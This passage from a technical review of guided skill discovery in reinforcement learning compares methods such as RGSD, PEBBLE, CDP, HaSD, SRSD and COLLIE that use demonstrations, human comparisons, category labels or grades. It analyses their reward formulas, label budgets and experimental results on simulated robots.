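where κ and C are constants. In some episodes z is the direction of a recording, and the reward teaches the agent to imitate it. In others z is a random direction, and the agent has to find out which behaviour fits. Suppose running and sidestepping lie at right angles and z lies halfway between them. By simply running, the agent earns 0.71κ per step plus the constant. It can earn up to κ by finding states that the encoder places halfway, so it has a reason to try something new but a familiar movement to fall back on.

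On a humanoid with 69 action dimensions, RGSD reproduced the recorded movements and found variations on them, while the humanoid trained with METRA moved its joints independently and without purpose. In later tasks that required a particular style of movement, RGSD followed the style more closely than imitation-based methods. Rho and colleagues removed some engineering techniques from ASE and from a variant called CALM to make the comparison cleaner, which may have weakened both. They say DoDont's guidance is too high-level for such a complex body, but they didn't include it in the comparison.

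The encoder was trained on only 20 recordings, so it has to extrapolate for states between them, much as DoDont's classifier does. The proof that the reward leads to correct imitation covers only states near a recording. Rho and colleagues reduce the risk by starting episodes from recorded poses and ending them when the robot falls. During discovery, they train a copy of the encoder and penalize the copy for drifting from the original.

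Demonstrations can also guide a policy without a discriminator. *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (2026) trains one humanoid policy on an imitation task and goal-reaching tasks together. The policy receives only the goal, not the recording it should follow, so that what it learns from imitation can carry over to goals no recording covers.

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how closely it follows the data, such as β in ASE, α in FB-CPR, or the share of episodes that RGSD spends on imitation. An intermediate setting can work best. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the unsupervised term F(s,a,z)ᵀz and left only the discriminator's signal, the humanoid did worse both on the reward tasks and at following recorded motions. Practising a wide range of tasks had apparently helped it to imitate.

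How far an agent should stray also depends on how much behaviour the data covers, and the amounts vary enormously.

| Method | Wanted examples | Unwanted examples |
|---|---|---|
| DDG | 10 expert trajectories per environment | 10 random trajectories |
| DoDont | 4 videos, or a whole dataset in the kitchen | 4 videos, or 10 in the kitchen |
| RGSD | 20 recordings | none |
| ASE | over 100 clips | none |
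| BFM-Zero | 40 recordings of several minutes | none |
| FB-CPR | 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours | none |

An agent given 29 hours of varied movement can stay close to the data and still learn a wide range of skills. DoDont uses four videos of running, and an agent that stayed equally close to those would learn little besides running in the directions shown. Its agent therefore has to explore beyond the videos, even though the classifier makes errors on unfamiliar states.

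Large collections of recordings exist for humanoids because they are shaped roughly like people. For a cheetah or a quadruped, researchers have to train an expert first, as Kim and colleagues did. Even for humanoids, demonstrations can be hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues left DoDont out of their humanoid tests for this reason, and motion-capture studios don't normally record a "twisted" way of walking.

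## Guidance from human comparisons of behaviour

Yang and colleagues used people's choices between videos of a "twisted" humanoid only to measure their results. Such choices can also train an agent, because a network given enough of them can learn which features of behaviour people care about.

### From choices to rewards

In preference learning, a teacher watches two equally long segments of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to give each step a reward r_H(s,a). It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns total rewards into the probability of a choice:

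P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of r_H over the steps of segments A and B. Training minimizes −log P for the choices the teacher made.

Suppose a robot walks round a puddle in segment A, and the model gives the three steps 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, a total of 2. In segment B the robot walks through the puddle, and the steps get 0.7, −0.4 and 0.7, a total of 1. The model then predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability 0.73. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the teacher chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the network more. Training on a choice of A raises the first total and lowers the second. Once they reach 2.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.88 and the loss has fallen to 0.13. When the teacher sees no difference, the answer counts as half a choice for each segment, and the loss is lowest if the totals are equal.

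One choice doesn't show which step of B was the bad one. The network has to learn that from other comparisons, such as those between segments that differ only in the puddle. A choice also doesn't show how much worse B was. A teacher who always picks the higher-scoring segment gives the same answers whether the penalty for a step in the puddle is 10 points or 100, as long as the order of the segments stays the same. If the model already predicts every answer correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, so the scale of r_H depends on when training stops and on any limits on the network's output.

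The zero point is also arbitrary. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so the probability stays the same. This is harmless if the agent adds r_H to its other rewards and all episodes have the same length. It would matter if r_H were a weight that multiplied the other rewards, because the agent would then receive nothing in states where r_H is zero.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, worked out a procedure for asking the questions, which the methods below borrow in large part:

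1. Let the agent explore without a teacher, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen.
2. At intervals, take pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience and ask the teacher to choose.
3. Retrain the reward model on all the answers so far.
4. Recompute the reward of every stored step with the new model, and train the agent on the result.

The first step is needed because a person can't sensibly choose between two clips of an untrained agent moving at random. The last step lets the agent reuse old experience that would otherwise carry outdated rewards. Lee and colleagues also tried to pick informative pairs, either those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed or those with a predicted probability close to one half. Both methods worked better than random selection on a quadruped but made no difference on simpler robots.

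After 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A simulated teacher, a program that chooses according to a known rule, made these comparisons. The researchers also compared one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a two-legged robot to walk on both legs with 200. Under the benchmark's own reward, the two-legged robot had earned top scores using only one leg.

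Each of those runs taught a single behaviour. In skill discovery, the reward model has to score many behaviours, including some that the agent hasn't yet found when the teacher makes the comparisons.

### Goals inside a preferred region

One way to avoid the second difficulty is to take the behaviour from existing recordings. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, did this for a robot arm in the simulated kitchen. They mixed 601 expert recordings with 601 of random movement, and a simulated human marked 120 of them as good or bad. A classifier extended those marks to the rest. Another network then learned skills by reproducing ten-action stretches of the recordings, giving more weight to those the classifier rated as good.

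In a second phase, the arm learned tasks such as opening the microwave by combining its skills. Most tasks took 300 to 1,000 comparisons. On five of the six tasks, it eventually did as well as a method that had only expert recordings and the true reward. Without the 120 marks, it solved none. But telling an expert from a random policy is about the easiest judgement a person could make, and skills copied from recordings can't go far beyond what the recordings show.

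Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, brought comparisons into exploration itself. In their method, CDP, the reward model scores states, and the program rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred region is then every visited state with a score of at least β:

Ŝ = { s : r_H(s) ≥ β }

A network next divides this region among the skills. It compresses each state in the region to one of a fixed number of codes, then tries to reconstruct the state from its code. After training, it gives the probability q(s|z) of state s given code z. DIAYN's discriminator instead predicts the code from the state. In CDP's last phase, skill z receives a reward of log q(s|z) at each step, so it learns to go to its own part of the region and stay there.

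While the agent is still exploring, its reward has three parts:

r = r_H(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(ŝ|z)

Here ρ(s) measures how often the agent visits s, and ŝ is a state in the preferred region. The agent therefore receives more reward in states that the teacher likes, in states it has rarely visited, and in the part of the region that belongs to its code. New experience leads to new queries, and the program then re-estimates the region and divides it again.

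Hussonnois and colleagues tried CDP in a square room where the agent starts in the middle and a simulated teacher prefers positions near a goal in the top right corner. They first tested only the idea of a region, by assuming that the agent had already seen the whole room and using the teacher's rule in place of a learned model. Skills spread evenly across the room without the region, but all went to the top right when it was used.

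A second test dropped both assumptions, so the agent explored for itself and learned the reward model from comparisons. CDP's exploration earned more reward under the teacher's rule than an existing exploration method, even when that method also received the learned reward. The extra gain presumably came from dividing the region among the skills, which gave the agent an incentive to travel there under each skill.

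When a robot has many joints, its skills can occupy different states but look alike to a person. CDP can therefore replace the state with the output of the reward model's last hidden layer, which should contain the features that affect the teacher's choices. This resembles DDG's projection, but the features come from comparisons instead of expert data. When the teacher preferred a cheetah that ran backwards, CDP learned no relevant skills from the full state. With the hidden layer, it learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers specified velocity as the feature to use.

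The threshold β controls how strict the region is. In the room, a low β allowed skills far from the goal, and a high β kept them close. On the cheetah, skills covered little distance at a low β and more at a high one, while their speeds varied most at 0.5. A user has to pick β without knowing where the useful skills will fall.

### A good goal by a bad route

Hussonnois and colleagues criticise their own earlier method because a preferred region constrains where a skill ends up but not how it gets there. In their example, a humanoid can deliver a glass of water to the same place by walking with it in its hand or by carrying it awkwardly on its back.

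CDP's last phase makes this problem worse. The reward log q(s|z) contains no human score and is high only near the skill's goal, so the agent collects more reward by arriving early. If a hazard lies between the start and the goal, the direct route through it yields more reward than a detour. In the researchers' later experiments, CDP chose safe goals but reached some of them by undesirable routes.

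HaSD, a 2025 method, adds a human term, η·r_H, to LSD's distance reward at every step. Since the distance reward depends almost entirely on where an episode ends, the human term determines which of two routes to the same end point earns more reward.

However, HaSD can express a preference about a route only if that preference breaks down into scores for single steps. A network that receives only the current position can learn that the middle of a hazard is bad, but not that the robot should turn a corner, because any position may lie on a straight path or a bent one. To get L-shaped paths, Hussonnois and colleagues had to give both the policy and the reward model the last three positions. The resulting skills were roughly L-shaped, even though LSD's reward favours straight lines.

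HaSD's unguided first phase replaces PEBBLE's first step. Hussonnois and colleagues hope that people's preferences will then develop with the skills, so that the agent can discover increasingly complex behaviour that people still approve of.

The published settings leave little time for this. In the two-dimensional room, the ten rounds of questions begin at step 30,000 and come every 12,000 steps, so the last is at about step 138,000 of a million. For the simulated robots, the last is at about step 600,000 of five or ten million. (The paper also says that the main experiments didn't limit the number of comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with these settings.) After the last round, the reward model stays fixed, like DoDont's classifier, and the teacher sees nothing the agent discovers during the rest of training, which is most of the run.

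### Results in the room and on robots

The two-dimensional test, Nav2D, takes place in a circular room with four fixed hazards. The agent starts in the centre, takes 75 steps and observes only its own position. The simulated teacher prefers trajectories that go far from the start and avoid the hazards.

LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while HaSD's covered most of the safe ground and avoided the hazards. Two versions of SMERL, one using the teacher's true rule as its task reward and the other using a reward model learned from comparisons, scored slightly better than HaSD on the teacher's rule but covered much less of the room. DIAYN and CDP did worse overall than the other methods.

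For a later task, the researchers trained a controller to reach random goals from random starting points, all outside the hazards. The controller chose a new code at every step. It received a reward only for reaching the goal and was given no information about hazards.

| Skills from | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
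| SMERL with the true rule | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's cost was 44 per cent lower than LSD's, and it reached almost as many goals. The controller didn't know where the hazards were, so the improvement presumably came from the skills, which steer away from a hazard whichever code the controller picks. The agent still entered hazards fairly often.

Hussonnois and colleagues rank the methods separately on goals and cost, then add the two ranks. HaSD comes first with a total of 4, while LSD and SMERL with preferences get 5 each. This treats one place on goals as equal to one place on cost. Someone whose robot could be destroyed in a hazard might well prefer the SMERL skills, which have a little over half of HaSD's cost but miss nearly a third of the goals.

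The other experiments used five robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tests: a point, a car, a racing car, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an ant. In Hazard-Room, the teacher again prefers travelling far while avoiding four hazards. Results for the point and the racing car followed the same pattern as in Nav2D. LSD failed to learn relevant skills with the car, Doggo and the ant. These robots covered little ground and incurred little safety cost, much like the robots that stood still in other safety tests.

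According to the paper, HaSD had to rely mostly on the human term on those three robots. This was possible because the teacher's rule gives points for distance from the start as well as penalising hazards, so it can reward a robot for moving when the discovery reward doesn't. But r_H doesn't contain the code z and gives the robot no reason to move differently under different codes, so the results on these robots are better evidence about ordinary preference learning than about guided discovery. A stronger discovery method such as METRA might have made a better test.

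HaSD still depended on a person to choose which part of the state its discovery term should consider, as DIAYN had. The robots sense hazards with a simulated lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects. Those readings stopped LSD from learning skills that move the robot around, so the researchers hid them from φ.

Push-Room tests relevance instead of safety. The robot starts in a corner, a box stands in the middle of the room, and the teacher prefers trajectories that move the box far from where it started. Hussonnois and colleagues counted the small squares of floor the box visited. With all five robots, HaSD's skills moved the box over more of the room than LSD's did. Unlike LSD's reward, the comparisons gave the robots an incentive to touch the box.

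### Choosing the trade-off afterwards

A single value of η fixes the balance between safety and coverage before anyone has seen the skills. η is also hard to choose because it multiplies a reward whose scale the comparisons don't determine. A value of 0.2 could produce a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

α-HaSD gives the policy the weight η (written α in the paper) as a further input, so the policy becomes π(a|s,z,η). At the start of each episode, the program draws a code and one of five weights (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1), then trains the policy on HaSD's reward with that weight. After training, a user can try different weights without retraining the policy or answering more questions.

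In Nav2D, a weight of zero gave skills much like LSD's, and higher weights gave safer skills that covered less ground. Most of the resulting skill sets matched or came close to the best trade-offs any method achieved. The policy also behaved sensibly at weights between those used in training, such as 0.4, but not at weights outside the training range.

An adjustable guidance weight suits a user who wants cautious skills near people and wider coverage in an empty warehouse. But if the program draws the five weights equally often, as described in the paper, a fifth of all episodes have a weight of zero, and in those the agent practises unguided behaviour until the end of training. This does no harm in simulation, but on a physical robot it would be risky and defeat much of the purpose of guidance. Leaving zero out of the list would be easy, but it would narrow the range of weights.

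### How many comparisons it takes

The settings add up to 1,280 comparisons for Nav2D, in ten rounds of 128, and 2,800 for the robots. Hussonnois and colleagues tested smaller numbers in Nav2D and found that HaSD scored lower on the teacher's rule as the number of comparisons fell. With 40 comparisons, HaSD was no better aligned than LSD, which receives none.

HaSD held up better than SMERL with preferences when comparisons were scarce, probably because SMERL puts the task reward first, so a poor reward model misleads it from the start. HaSD can fall back on its discovery term. This maintains coverage but doesn't protect the robot, because the agent explores without guidance when the reward model is useless.

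This approach needs many comparisons, partly because each one gives at most one bit of information about two whole segments. HaSD also picks its pairs at random, so many may show two equally safe walks. Luan and colleagues, who use a multiplied weight, warn that reward models trained on limited data can be unstable. The number of comparisons needed also grows with the variety of skills. In later tests by Hussonnois et al., HaSD given 1,400 comparisons covered the wanted sectors of a circular room markedly less well when there were four or more sectors.

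Almost all of these numbers come from simulated teachers, which don't tire or misread images. In the one test of HaSD with people, the researchers answered 1,400 questions in an hour. They could work this fast because each segment appeared as a still image of the agent's path through the room. They trained a reward model on their answers, then used it as the teacher while training α-HaSD. The overall quality of the trade-offs was similar to that with the true rule. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to noise, including errors passed on by the reward model.

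The test shows that human answers can produce a usable reward model, at least in a simple room and when the people answering designed the task. HaSD differs from methods with guidance fixed in advance because teachers can respond to what the agent discovers during training. The test doesn't cover this, because the teachers answered before training began. The segments they judged came from earlier runs of α-HaSD, which had already learned varied skills with a teacher's help. Someone starting with a new robot would have no such collection and would have to judge whatever skills LSD learned first.

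A still image also can't show whether a robot is limping or about to fall. People would need video to judge such behaviour, as in PEBBLE's human tests, where up to 200 comparisons took as much as an hour. At that pace, the 2,800 comparisons for a single robot could take 14 hours.

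## Guidance from human labels on single behaviours

People would spend some of that time on pairs of clips they can't tell apart. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves compared pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the one in which the robot did its task better. They judged 60 pairs for each size of gap in true return. As the gap shrank, they chose the clip with the higher return less often, although they knew the tasks well.

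A common method for choosing informative pairs makes this worse. PEBBLE can select the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, and Mu and colleagues show that these tend to be pairs of nearly equal quality. Suppose each model's estimate of the gap between two segments is off by about 1. If the true gap is 5, the models put the probability that a person prefers the better segment between 0.98 and 1, so they hardly disagree. If the true gap is 0, their predictions range from 0.27 to 0.73. The program therefore selects the equal pair, which a person can't rank either.

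*CLARIFY* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many answers are lost this way. People judged clips of a two-legged walking robot and could skip a question if the answer was unclear. When pairs were chosen by disagreement between models, people answered 53 per cent of the questions and got 67 per cent of those right, which is about 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones per 100 questions. The paper's own method uses the skipped questions to learn which pairs to avoid, and it raised these figures to 63 and 87 per cent, or about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called around 60 per cent of very similar pairs indistinguishable, but when they chose, they were right over 80 per cent of the time at every level of similarity. Letting people skip questions therefore prevents many errors, but the time spent on skipped questions is still lost.

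Choosing better pairs can make comparisons somewhat more useful. S-EPOA uses skill discovery to choose them. It first learns skills, then pairs segments from skills with different predicted returns, on the grounds that different skills look different. Luan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that guided skill discovery makes the problem with comparisons worse, because feedback is sparse and there are many possible tasks. Both claims can be true, because a robot walking north looks different from one walking east, but someone who only wants it to stay out of a hole has no reason to prefer either.

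That person could easily say that each walk is fine. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on human ratings of single trajectories in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and two skill discovery methods from 2026 use labels of this kind. However, labelling requires a fixed standard. Someone who can tell which of two gaits is smoother may not know whether either is smooth enough, or may answer differently the next day.

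### Naming the behaviour

Comparisons also don't show which kind of behaviour the teacher had in mind. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to learn both running and jumping, and judges half of the comparisons by running and half by jumping. Given a good run and a good jump, the teacher picks each half the time, as would a teacher with no preference.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that different mixtures of k Plackett–Luce models can produce exactly the same data when there are no more than 2k − 1 items. These models extend Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several items. With two models the limit is three items, and a comparison ranks only two. Hussonnois et al. cite this result for their claim that comparisons alone can't identify several kinds of behaviour. A teacher can avoid the problem by stating the kind of behaviour before each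 comparison, but then the teacher might as well give that label and skip the comparison.

Their method, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), does so. A person looks at a 25-step segment and decides whether it contains any relevant behaviour. If it doesn't, the label is "irrelevant". Otherwise, the person picks the best-fitting kind, such as "running" or "jumping". A neural network then learns a score q(c|s,a) for each category c at each step, and predicts the label of a segment σ as

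p(c|σ) = exp( Σₜ q(c|sₜ,aₜ) ) / Σ_c′ exp( Σₜ q(c′|sₜ,aₜ) )

where c′ runs over all the categories. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with categories competing in place of segments.

The code z has two parts. One consists of random numbers, as in other methods, and the other assigns the skill to one of the relevant kinds. Each kind gets an equal share of the codes, because otherwise all skills might collapse into whichever kind is easiest to learn. If c_z is the kind assigned to code z, the agent receives at each step

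r_rel = log [ exp q(c_z|s,a) / Σ_c exp q(c|s,a) ]

With four relevant kinds of behaviour plus "irrelevant", a network that can't distinguish the five categories gives each a probability of 0.2, and the reward is −1.61. If the network gives the assigned kind a probability of 0.9 at some step, the reward rises to −0.11. If a skill assigned to running produces an excellent jump, the network might give running a probability of 0.02, and the reward would be −3.91. The agent therefore can't get a high reward by performing a different kind of behaviour well.

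This is essentially DIAYN's reward with human categories in place of arbitrary codes, and it has the same limit. Once the network is certain that the robot is running, there is nothing more to gain by running faster or elsewhere. SRSD therefore adds two rewards from an existing unsupervised method, ComSD, which maximizes mutual information in the form H(S) − H(S|Z). One reward makes the states of each skill recognisable, and the other favours states unlike those the agent has already seen. The full reward is

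r = r_explore + r_diverse + w·r_rel

Here w is the fraction of the label budget used so far, so guidance reaches full strength with the last label. For the simulated robots, the program requests 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 1,400 runs out at about step 200,000 of two million. After that, nobody sees what the agent discovers, a weakness that HaSD shares.

### How often an answer is useful

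Hussonnois et al. also argue that labels remain useful as the number of kinds grows, whereas informative comparisons become rarer. Let |C| be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn segment is irrelevant. They assume that the remaining |C| − 1 kinds are equally common, so the probability that a segment shows any particular one is

x = (1 − p)/(|C| − 1)

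In their analysis, a label is informative if the segment shows any relevant kind, which has probability 1 − p. For a comparison, the teacher first selects one kind. The comparison is informative only if the first segment shows that kind and the other doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). As |C| grows, 1 − p stays the same, while x(1 − x) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/|C|.

The proof therefore counts labels about any kind, but comparisons about only one kind. The last column below counts labels by the same standard the proof uses for comparisons, with p = 0.5.

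| Relevant kinds | Label shows any kind | Comparison informs about the chosen kind | Label shows the chosen kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 50% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

As the number of kinds grows, labels for any one kind become rarer about as fast as informative comparisons do. Labels still have an advantage, because a segment that shows jumping gives a useful label even when the program is trying to learn about running. Suppose each kind needs 50 informative answers. Under the same assumptions, four kinds take 400 labels or about 1,830 comparisons, and 16 kinds take 1,600 labels or about 26,400 comparisons. (The numbers of comparisons would halve if it didn't matter which of the two segments showed the chosen kind.) So the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with its square.

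The assumptions also favour labels by counting a comparison between two runs as uninformative. The comparison could teach the agent which run is better, which the label "running" cannot do because it is the same for both.

Some kinds are also much more common than others. When Hussonnois et al. drew segments at random, more than half of the labels were "irrelevant", and for a one-legged hopping robot only 2 per cent were for a relevant kind. SRSD therefore uses its predictor to sort candidate segments, discards those predicted to be irrelevant, and takes equal numbers from each predicted kind. This raised the share of relevant labels above 50 per cent for every robot, and to 79 per cent for a two-legged walker. But if the predictor classifies an unusual jump as irrelevant, the person is never asked to label it and can't correct the mistake.

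### Tests with named behaviours

The main experiments used simulated walker, quadruped, cheetah and hopper robots. The relevant kinds of behaviour were the later tasks themselves, and a simulated teacher derived its labels from the rewards for those tasks. The experiments therefore mostly test whether the agent learned its guidance, as do Luan and colleagues' downstream tests. SRSD and HaSD each received 1,400 answers. The other baselines were LSD, ComSD, its forerunner CIC, and an agent with no prior training. After discovery, each method had 100,000 steps on a task, using the first 4,000 to pick a good skill and the rest to train it further.

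Hussonnois et al. report the probability that SRSD beats another method on a randomly chosen task. It was above one half against every baseline, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The main exception was HaSD, which SRSD clearly beat only after the further training. This gain is smaller than the calculation for four kinds would suggest, since labels should have supplied several times as many informative answers.

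The difference was clearer in the circular room where the kinds are sectors for the agent to visit. HaSD had struggled there with four or more sectors, but SRSD's skills covered 16 fairly evenly using 1,400 labels, an average of fewer than 90 per sector.

SRSD's skills included backflips by the cheetah and the hopper. Other groups treat flipping as damage to be avoided, but the researchers had listed it as a relevant behaviour. Leaving it off the list would produce fewer flips, but SRSD has no label for danger, so a robot that falls down the stairs and one that stands still are both labelled "irrelevant".

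SRSD did worse with fewer labels, but even with only 40 labels, its skills outperformed ComSD's. In another test, the simulated teacher gave wrong answers at random. An error rate of 10 per cent did little harm, but rates above 50 per cent made the skills perform much worse before further training.

The researchers also labelled segments from the four-sector room themselves. They gave 400 labels during training, in 12 sessions of a minute and a half each. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, even though the researchers disagreed with the labelling program on 30 per cent of segments. For example, they often accepted a path that ended just outside a sector, while the program rejected it.

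Each label took 2.7 seconds, no faster than the comparisons for HaSD, which took 2.6 seconds each. In both tests, each segment was a still image of a path. For such simple pictures, labelling can save time only if it needs fewer answers.

### Grading instead of naming

In COLLIE, which Luan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the teacher grades 20-step segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2) instead of naming them. In the experiments, the simulated teacher calls a segment bad if the robot is in an undesirable state at any step, good if every state is desirable, and neutral otherwise.

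All 20 states then receive the segment's label, so 40 labelled segments give 800 labelled states. If a robot steps into a hole in the last state of a segment, the 19 safe states before it are labelled bad too. This makes the agent more cautious near the edges of hazards.

COLLIE doesn't train a network on these labels. To grade a new state s, it finds the nearest bad, neutral and good states in the latent space that METRA learns anyway. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances from φ(s) to those three states. The guidance signal is an average of the grades 0, 1 and 2 in which nearer examples count for more:

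w(s) = (0·e^(−d₀) + 1·e^(−d₁) + 2·e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

If the distances are 1, 3 and 5, the three exponentials are about 0.368, 0.050 and 0.007. Their shares of the total are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so w is 0.117 + 2 × 0.016, or about 0.15. More examples show how the formula behaves:

| Nearest bad | Nearest neutral | Nearest good | w(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.15 |
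| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 103 | 105 | 0.15 |

A state almost equally close to good and bad examples gets a weight near 1, as if it were neutral. The last row shows a more troubling problem: the weight doesn't reflect whether a state is unlike anything a person has labelled. It depends only on the difference between the distances, so a state 101 units from the nearest label gets the same weight as one a single unit away if that difference is the same. DoDont's classifier has a similar problem, although COLLIE can ask for more labels to correct its mistakes.

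The signal can also change abruptly. Most of the tests involve only bad and neutral labels. If we leave the empty category out of the average, w is 0.5 halfway between a bad and a neutral example. Each step changes φ by at most 1. If the robot walks straight towards the neutral example and φ changes by the full amount, one step brings it 1 closer to the neutral example and takes it 1 further from the bad one, so w jumps to 0.88. A second such step raises w to 0.98. COLLIE's reward relies on w being nearly equal in neighbouring states, but w differs sharply between neighbouring states at such a boundary.

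### Close in time, similar in value

Spreading a few labels over many states works only if states close together in the latent space are about equally desirable. Luan and colleagues call such a space semantically coherent. Formally, for every tolerance ε > 0 there must be a distance δ > 0 such that any two states within δ of each other in the latent space have the same grade with probability at least 1 − ε.

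COLLIE can't train for this directly because most states have no grade. But a robot's situation seldom changes much from one step to the next, so if it is safe now, it will probably be safe a moment later. COLLIE therefore requires consecutive states to have nearby latent points, ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1, the same constraint as in METRA. It learns this latent space from millions of unlabelled steps, with almost no human effort.

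However, they need coherence, meaning that states close together in latent space have similar grades, and this constraint does not guarantee it. The constraint only requires states close together in time to be close together in latent space. It sets no minimum distance between a good state and a bad one, and a map that sent every state to the same point would satisfy it. The distance reward prevents this collapse by spreading out whatever takes a long time to traverse, mainly the robot's position.

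This works well for large areas of floor. A robot needs many steps to get from the middle of a safe area to the middle of a hole, so φ can keep them apart, and only the few steps that cross the edge contradict the assumption. Near a narrow hazard, a larger share of steps cross an edge.

Falls are harder because φ may hardly represent posture. It could then map an upright robot and a fallen one on the same spot to almost the same point, and a label on one would apply to the other. Even if φ does represent posture, it can place the two states at most a few units apart, because a robot can fall in a few steps. That would still be enough for a clear signal, since a difference of 2 between distances changes the weights by a factor of about seven.

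Luan and colleagues use nearly the same example to argue against Euclidean distance between raw states. They point out that a stable robot and a fallen one in the same place may differ only in a few angles, yet people judge them very differently. The two states may also be only a few steps apart in time.

COLLIE nevertheless scored 216 in safe state coverage on HalfCheetah Not-Flip, compared with 187 for METRA, possibly because the cheetah moves along a line, so its position needs only one latent dimension and another may be free for posture. A robot that walks in two dimensions and can fall over would be a harder test.

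### What the error bound covers

Luan and colleagues back their signal with a theorem about a simplified version of it, which gives each state the grade with the largest share in the average. That is always the grade of the nearest labelled state, so the simplified version is a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest methods in machine learning. The theorem compares its error rate with P*, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

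error rate ≤ 2P* − (3/2)·P*²

The proof follows a result that Cover and Hart published in 1967. Suppose people would give state s the grade k with probability η_k. With unlimited labels, the nearest labelled state is so similar to s that the same probabilities apply to it. The chance that the two grades agree is then η₀² + η₁² + η₂². The most likely grade has probability 1 − P*, and the sum of squares is smallest when the other two grades share the remaining P* equally. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most

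1 − (1 − P*)² − P*²/2 = 2P* − (3/2)·P*²

If the best possible classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong at most 18.5 per cent of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited, independently drawn labels in every category, but COLLIE usually has 40 labels. Each covers 20 consecutive states, which are far from independent, and the program selects the segments rather than drawing them at random. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) cautions that a selective labelling scheme ultimately has to be chosen by how it behaves with finite samples, which a limit of this kind doesn't describe.

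The proof has another gap that more labels wouldn't fix. It relies on the nearest labelled state converging to s, but COLLIE finds the nearest point in latent space. If φ maps an upright robot and a fallen one to the same point, the nearest example may have the wrong label however many labels there are. A person could easily label both robots correctly, so P* is zero and so is the error bound, yet the classifier could be wrong half the time. The theorem would hold if P* referred to the best classifier that uses only φ(s), but it would then assume that the latent space preserves the information a coherent latent space is supposed to preserve.

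The agent also receives the average grade rather than the winning one. In the fourth row of the table above, the weight is 0.95 even though the nearest example is bad. The case for COLLIE therefore depends on its experiments.

### Choosing which segments to label

Because the formula gives confident weights far from any label, COLLIE needs labels spread across the states the robot visits. In each session it draws 50 candidate segments and asks about the five that are least like what people have already labelled. For each state it calculates

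H(s) ≈ log( 1 + average distance from s to its 5 nearest labelled states )

and adds these values over the segment. In the first session, when there is nothing to compare with, it picks segments at random.

On Ant, the sessions come every 1,000 rounds after a warm-up of 2,000, so 40 labels keep people involved until around round 9,000 of 10,000. A person can therefore react to skills that appear late in training, which is impossible in HaSD and SRSD as published. (For the camera-based robots, the listed settings would give at most 20 labels, while the paper reports 100, so those runs must have used different settings.)

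Luan and colleagues compared this rule with three others. The figures are average safe state coverage.

| Segments to label | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar in raw state (COLLIE) | 1,149 | 1,333 | 330 |
| Unfamiliar in latent space | 951 | 1,285 | 344 |
| Uncertain grade | 1,034 | 1,059 | −80 |
| Random | 634 | 1,258 | 41 |

The paper reports that COLLIE's rule consistently does better than the alternatives, but the latent version scored slightly higher on Ant Range. Elsewhere, the paper also gives COLLIE's score on Ant Range as 362. Querying states with uncertain grades did particularly badly on Ant Range. This makes sense given the formula, because a state far from every label can have a very confident grade, so a program that queries only uncertain states will never query it.

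The best rule measures distance between raw states, which is a little odd because Luan and colleagues reject that distance as a basis for grading. They suspect this is because the latent space is still too poorly developed in the early sessions. Using raw states also lets the program detect an unusual posture that φ leaves out, even if the label then has little effect.

### Fewer labels and wrong labels

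COLLIE scores lower with fewer labels. The table gives safe state coverage with the standard deviation over five runs, and METRA is the case without labels.

| Labels | Ant North | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 |
| 20 | 1,036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 |
| 10 | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 |
| None (METRA) | −1,426 ± 756 | 1,179 ± 147 |

On Ant North, even ten labels helped a lot on average. But the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so some runs must have gone much worse than others, and a user who trains one robot gets only one run. On Ant Hole, ten labels gave much lower coverage than none. Ten segments can hardly outline four holes and the safe ground between them, and mistaken grades would keep the robot away from safe areas. If the program still asked five questions per session, it would have stopped asking after two sessions, which may also explain part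 of the loss.

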